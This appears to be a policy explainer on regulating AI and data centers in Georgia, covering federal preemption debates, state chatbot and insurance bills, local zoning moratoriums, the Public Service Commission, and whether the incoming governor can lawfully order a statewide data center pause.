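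Trump's position is therefore the largest obstacle. On the day he signed the accord, he promised never to "stifle the growth" of AI. Two weeks earlier, he had called the idea that AI would take over and destroy the world a "hoax". He might still accept a modest law, particularly one based on steps he has already endorsed. The White House has a list of goals for Congress, including protecting children and preventing electricity costs from surging. In the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), Owen Daniels of Georgetown University suggested that Democrats align their proposals with that list, though he doubted the result would satisfy their voters.

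Democrats also haven't agreed among themselves on which ideas should go into a final bill or which committee should write it. Some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against a special House panel on AI because it would take over part of their work.

Disclosure rules and outside audits seem the most likely to pass while Trump is president. Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, says both already have support from large AI developers and safety advocates. A licensing system would require much bigger concessions from Republicans. A law requiring only disclosure and audits would still be a real change from the accord, because companies that ignored it could face penalties.

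### Georgia's own AI laws

Georgia's legislature can regulate AI companies too, and in 2026 it passed two bills on AI. Senate Bill 540 would require companion chatbots, which people use for conversation or emotional support, to remind users that they are talking to a bot. Senate Bill 444 requires a human, not AI or other software alone, to decide whether health insurance covers a patient's procedure.

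The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported in May that Kemp had signed SB 444 that spring but didn't say whether he had signed SB 540. In Georgia, a bill passed at the end of a session becomes law without the governor's signature unless he vetoes it within 40 days of adjournment, so SB 540 would have become law by about mid-May if he took no action. The newspaper's summary doesn't mention penalties under either bill.

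Both laws are narrow. An insurer can still use AI to recommend denying a claim, as long as a person makes the final decision. If that person has a minute for each case and nearly always approves the software's recommendation, patients may not notice much difference. The chatbot reminder requirement is easier to follow, but many users presumably know they're talking to software. Neither law covers how a company like OpenAI trains its models or keeps them from hacking.

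Georgia's lawmakers have a reason to be cautious about regulating AI. The White House has threatened a strong response to states it thinks go too far, and in December 2025 Trump signed an executive order that directs the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and puts some federal broadband money at risk for states that have them. The order can't cancel a Georgia law by itself, but a lawsuit would cost the state money even if it won, and losing broadband funds would hurt rural Georgia most.

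Congress could go further and preempt state law, even barring states from regulating a subject at all. In 2025, a Senate committee wrote a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation and tied it to broadband funding, as Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* describes. The full Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

Obernolte and Trahan released a more limited draft in June 2026. It would have put a three-year block on state laws about how companies build AI models but left alone most laws on how people and businesses use them. *US Federal*, an analysis by the law firm DLA Piper, gives rules on companion chatbots as an example of what would survive. SB 540 would therefore probably have survived, as would SB 444, which covers how insurers use AI. But Georgia couldn't have enforced a law like California's or New York's, which set safety rules for frontier developers.

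Charlie Bullock thought the draft was the best federal framework yet, but that its preemption of state laws would make it do more harm than good. He argued for fixing the preemption in *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock 2026). The main argument for preemption is that companies, especially small ones, find it hard to follow fifty sets of rules. By December, sponsors had moved toward Bullock's position, and all three major bills would leave stronger state laws in place.

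If a federal law set minimum safety rules for AI companies and let states add their own, Georgia's legislature would have more freedom than it has had to pass further rules without fearing that Congress had already overridden them. Such a law isn't certain, because lawmakers still disagree about whether federal law should preempt state rules, and Democrats need votes from Republicans who may ask for preemption in return.

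### What counties and cities can do

A data center needs land with the right zoning, and Georgia's constitution gives counties and cities the power to zone. They can reject a rezoning request, limit noise and building size, or require a minimum distance from homes. They can also adopt a moratorium on new applications while they write better rules.

Chamblee's 180-day pause on data center applications, for example, gives the city until around January 2027 to decide where data centers should go and under what conditions. The city then has to extend the pause, adopt new rules or start taking applications again. A short pause is easier to defend in court than an open-ended one because the city can show that it needs the time for planning.

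A moratorium on new applications usually can't stop a project that already has its approvals. Georgia's courts recognize an owner's vested right to build under the old rules if the owner has a valid permit or has spent heavily in reliance on official assurances. Opponents therefore need to act early, but they often don't learn about a project in time.

OpenAI chose an industrial site in Effingham County for its planned data center and met with local officials and utilities before the announcement. Residents got only one day's notice of an open house about the $20 billion project, according to the Statesboro Herald's *Kemp touts data centers, calls AI 'scary' but essential*. At the open house, Beth Remmes of the environmental group Georgia Interfaith Power & Light asked about the diesel generators. Staff told her the generators would back up only a small part of the system, and she wanted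 to see the amount in writing.

Opponents of another giant data center, approved in rural Georgia in August, also complained that officials had made the deal in secret, while supporters expected the project to bring in millions of dollars, according to WSB-TV's *After giant Georgia data center approval, Warnock pushes for state moratorium* (2026).

Local opposition disrupted at least 120 data center proposals across the country in the first half of 2026, according to Data Center Watch, a research project backed by an AI security company. Georgia's officials may feel similar pressure even in Republican areas. In the AJC's April poll, nearly 53% of likely Republican primary voters and more than 75% of likely Democratic primary voters disapproved of a data center in their community, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Bottoms, Jackson clash over data centers. Both have history with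 the industry* (2026).

Kemp wants to leave the decision to local governments. He argues that the state shouldn't push data centers on communities that don't want them or keep them out of communities that do. This argument works well for noise and land use, which mostly affect people nearby, but less well for electricity. Georgia Power's customers across the state share any costs that a data center doesn't cover, while only one county gets the property tax. If a county rejects a project and the developer builds in the next county instead, Georgia Power customers in the first county can still end up helping to pay for the power plants that supply it.

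### The Public Service Commission

The PSC can't forbid a data center, but it regulates Georgia Power's plants and rates. All five commissioners were Republicans when they approved the utility's expansion in December 2025. By then, voters had elected two Democrats, Alicia Johnson and Peter Hubbard, who took their seats in January 2026.

Hubbard's seat was on the ballot again in November 2026, as was the seat of Tricia Pridemore, a Republican who didn't run for another term. Georgians elect commissioners statewide, and every Democrat running statewide won. Democrats should therefore hold a majority on the commission from January, with three of the five seats.

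The PSC's new majority could affect data centers most quickly through Georgia Power's contracts with very large customers. If PSC staff object to a contract, the majority has enough votes to stop it. The majority could also rewrite the rule governing these contracts, for example by raising minimum bills or covering sites smaller than 100 MW.

Undoing the 2025 expansion would be harder. Even if the commission reversed its approval and a plant already under construction were canceled, state law generally allows a utility to recover what it spent on a plant the commission had certified, so households might pay for a plant that never produces electricity.

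The PSC does not control electric membership cooperatives, so stricter terms for Georgia Power could lead some developers to buy power from cooperatives instead. Only the legislature could apply the same protection to customers of both Georgia Power and the cooperatives.

### Why the legislature hasn't passed a data center law

Georgia's legislature came closest to limiting data centers in 2024. Both chambers passed a bill to suspend the sales tax exemption for new projects for two years, but Kemp vetoed it. Republican lawmakers blocked further attempts in 2025 and 2026.

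At the start of the 2026 session, members of both parties seemed eager to act. Their proposals ranged from a moratorium on new data centers to ending the tax break. None passed, even after the state published its estimate that the break cost $2.5 billion, according to *Where they stand* (Bunch, 2026).

Other bills would have banned utilities from passing data centers' power costs on to households. Chuck Hufstetler, a Republican state senator from Rome, was one sponsor. Georgia Power and the PSC's Republicans argued that the commission's rule for large customers already protected households. Supporters of a law could reply that the rule doesn't cover the cooperatives and that a future commission could change it. The risk of a change probably matters less to Democrats now that their party should control the PSC, but they could lose control in a later election.

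Kemp vetoed the 2024 bill to suspend the incentives, but his successor, Bottoms, has blamed them for much of the data center construction in Georgia and would presumably sign a similar bill. To pass one, she will need some Republican votes if Republicans still hold either chamber of the legislature. They controlled both before November, when voters elected the whole legislature. Lau and colleagues counted six additional states where Democrats will have full control of the government, without saying whether Georgia is one.

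Hufstetler's bill and the 2024 vote suggest that she could find some, especially on power bills. A statewide moratorium would be harder to pass because it would stop projects even in counties that want them, and Kemp and Jackson both defended local control.

### Bottoms's promised pause

Bottoms and Jackson both promised limits on data centers. Jackson wanted to let local governments reject projects, make developers pay for infrastructure and set tougher environmental standards. Bottoms wanted to stop new projects across the state while officials studied their effects on electric bills, local utilities and nearby communities.

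Jackson and Bottoms each accused the other of being too close to the industry. The AJC found that Jackson had invested in a large data center project in Texas. As mayor of Atlanta, Bottoms led the city's development authority in 2018 when it approved a tax break for a Georgia Tech building that includes a data center, though a much smaller one than those now causing protests. Jackson also demanded that Bottoms release a list of the clients she had as a consultant. She said she would do so when he disclosed his own records.

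Bottoms became more specific during the campaign about how she would impose the pause. In April she said she would "ask for" one. After the election, she told CBS that she would sign an executive order and then work out what else the state needed to do "administratively". The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported that it was unclear whether the pause would survive a legal challenge.

The order could forbid companies to build, or it could tell state agencies to stop helping them and to review their permits more carefully. The second kind would be much easier to defend.

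### Whether a governor can order one

The strongest objection to a construction ban by governor's order is the separation of powers. Under Georgia's constitution, the General Assembly makes laws and the governor carries them out. An order telling private companies that they may not build on their own land looks like a new law, especially after the legislature considered a moratorium and didn't pass one. Courts are often skeptical when a governor orders something lawmakers have declined to enact.

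The constitution's zoning provision is another problem for Bottoms. It gives zoning power to counties and cities and lets the legislature set procedures for using it. A county that wanted a data center could argue that the governor has no role in the decision. Developers who already have permits could also argue that an order can't take away their vested rights.

Companies might also claim that the state owes them compensation for land they can't use. That claim is weaker against a short pause. In 2002, the US Supreme Court ruled that a 32-month moratorium on building around Lake Tahoe did not automatically require payment to landowners. A court would have to consider the circumstances, including how long the pause lasted and how much the owner had already spent.

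A governor's broad authority over the executive branch supports Bottoms's position. State agencies recruit companies, and state environmental regulators issue air permits for large backup generators and permits for large water withdrawals. As governor, she could order agencies to stop recruiting data centers and to study their combined effects. Regulators could use the findings in permit reviews, within the limits of the law. A slower review could delay a project even if the county had approved it.

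That power is limited too, because state law sets the standards for a permit, and a company that meets them could sue if regulators refused to decide. Bottoms could not suspend the tax exemption by order, since it is part of state law. She also could not direct the PSC, because voters elect its members separately.

Emergency powers are another possible basis, but probably a poor one. Georgia's governor can declare an emergency for events such as a natural disaster. Each declaration lasts 30 days unless the governor renews it, and the legislature can end it. Bottoms would have to persuade a court that the slow growth of an industry, mostly under permits from local governments, is an emergency.

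Supporters can point to other states. In July, New York governor Kathy Hochul signed an order that pauses new data centers using more than 50 megawatts for up to a year, with several exemptions, according to Buffalo Toronto Public Media's *Push still on for more extensive data center legislation* (2026). Governors from Texas to Pennsylvania had begun pausing data centers by August, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *How Brian Kemp became the champion of Georgia’s data center future* (2026). Governors of both parties are thus willing to try, but a Georgia court would apply Georgia's constitution. New York's legislature had passed a one-year moratorium a month before Hochul acted, which makes it harder to argue that she was defying lawmakers.

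Democrats also won the attorney general's office, which represents the state in court, so Bottoms is less likely to disagree with the attorney general over whether to defend the order.

An order to state agencies would probably survive a court challenge, at least in part, but it would stop fewer projects than a ban on all new construction. Such a ban probably wouldn't survive without a law behind it.

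### Objections from business

The data center industry has said it won't support a statewide moratorium. Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition, its trade association, warned that a policy with a short-term view can have significant long-term effects, because a company that needs to open a site by a certain date may choose another state and stay there. He also conceded that the industry had to do more to earn local communities' trust.

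Chris Clark, the president of the Georgia Chamber of Commerce, was most concerned about projects already underway. He argued that stopping them would send an anti-business message after decades in which governors of both parties had welcomed investment. This is a strong objection to a pause that covers sites under construction, but a much weaker one to a pause that covers only new proposals, which is what Bottoms described during the campaign.

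Clark's other concern, that developers might leave, is harder to assess. Justice and Shepherd estimated that most of Georgia's data centers would have come without the tax exemption, which suggests that the state has other attractions. But they didn't study a moratorium, and developers willing to pay higher taxes might not accept a year's delay. The risk would be smaller if the order had a fixed end date and clear conditions for resuming construction, because developers could plan around it.
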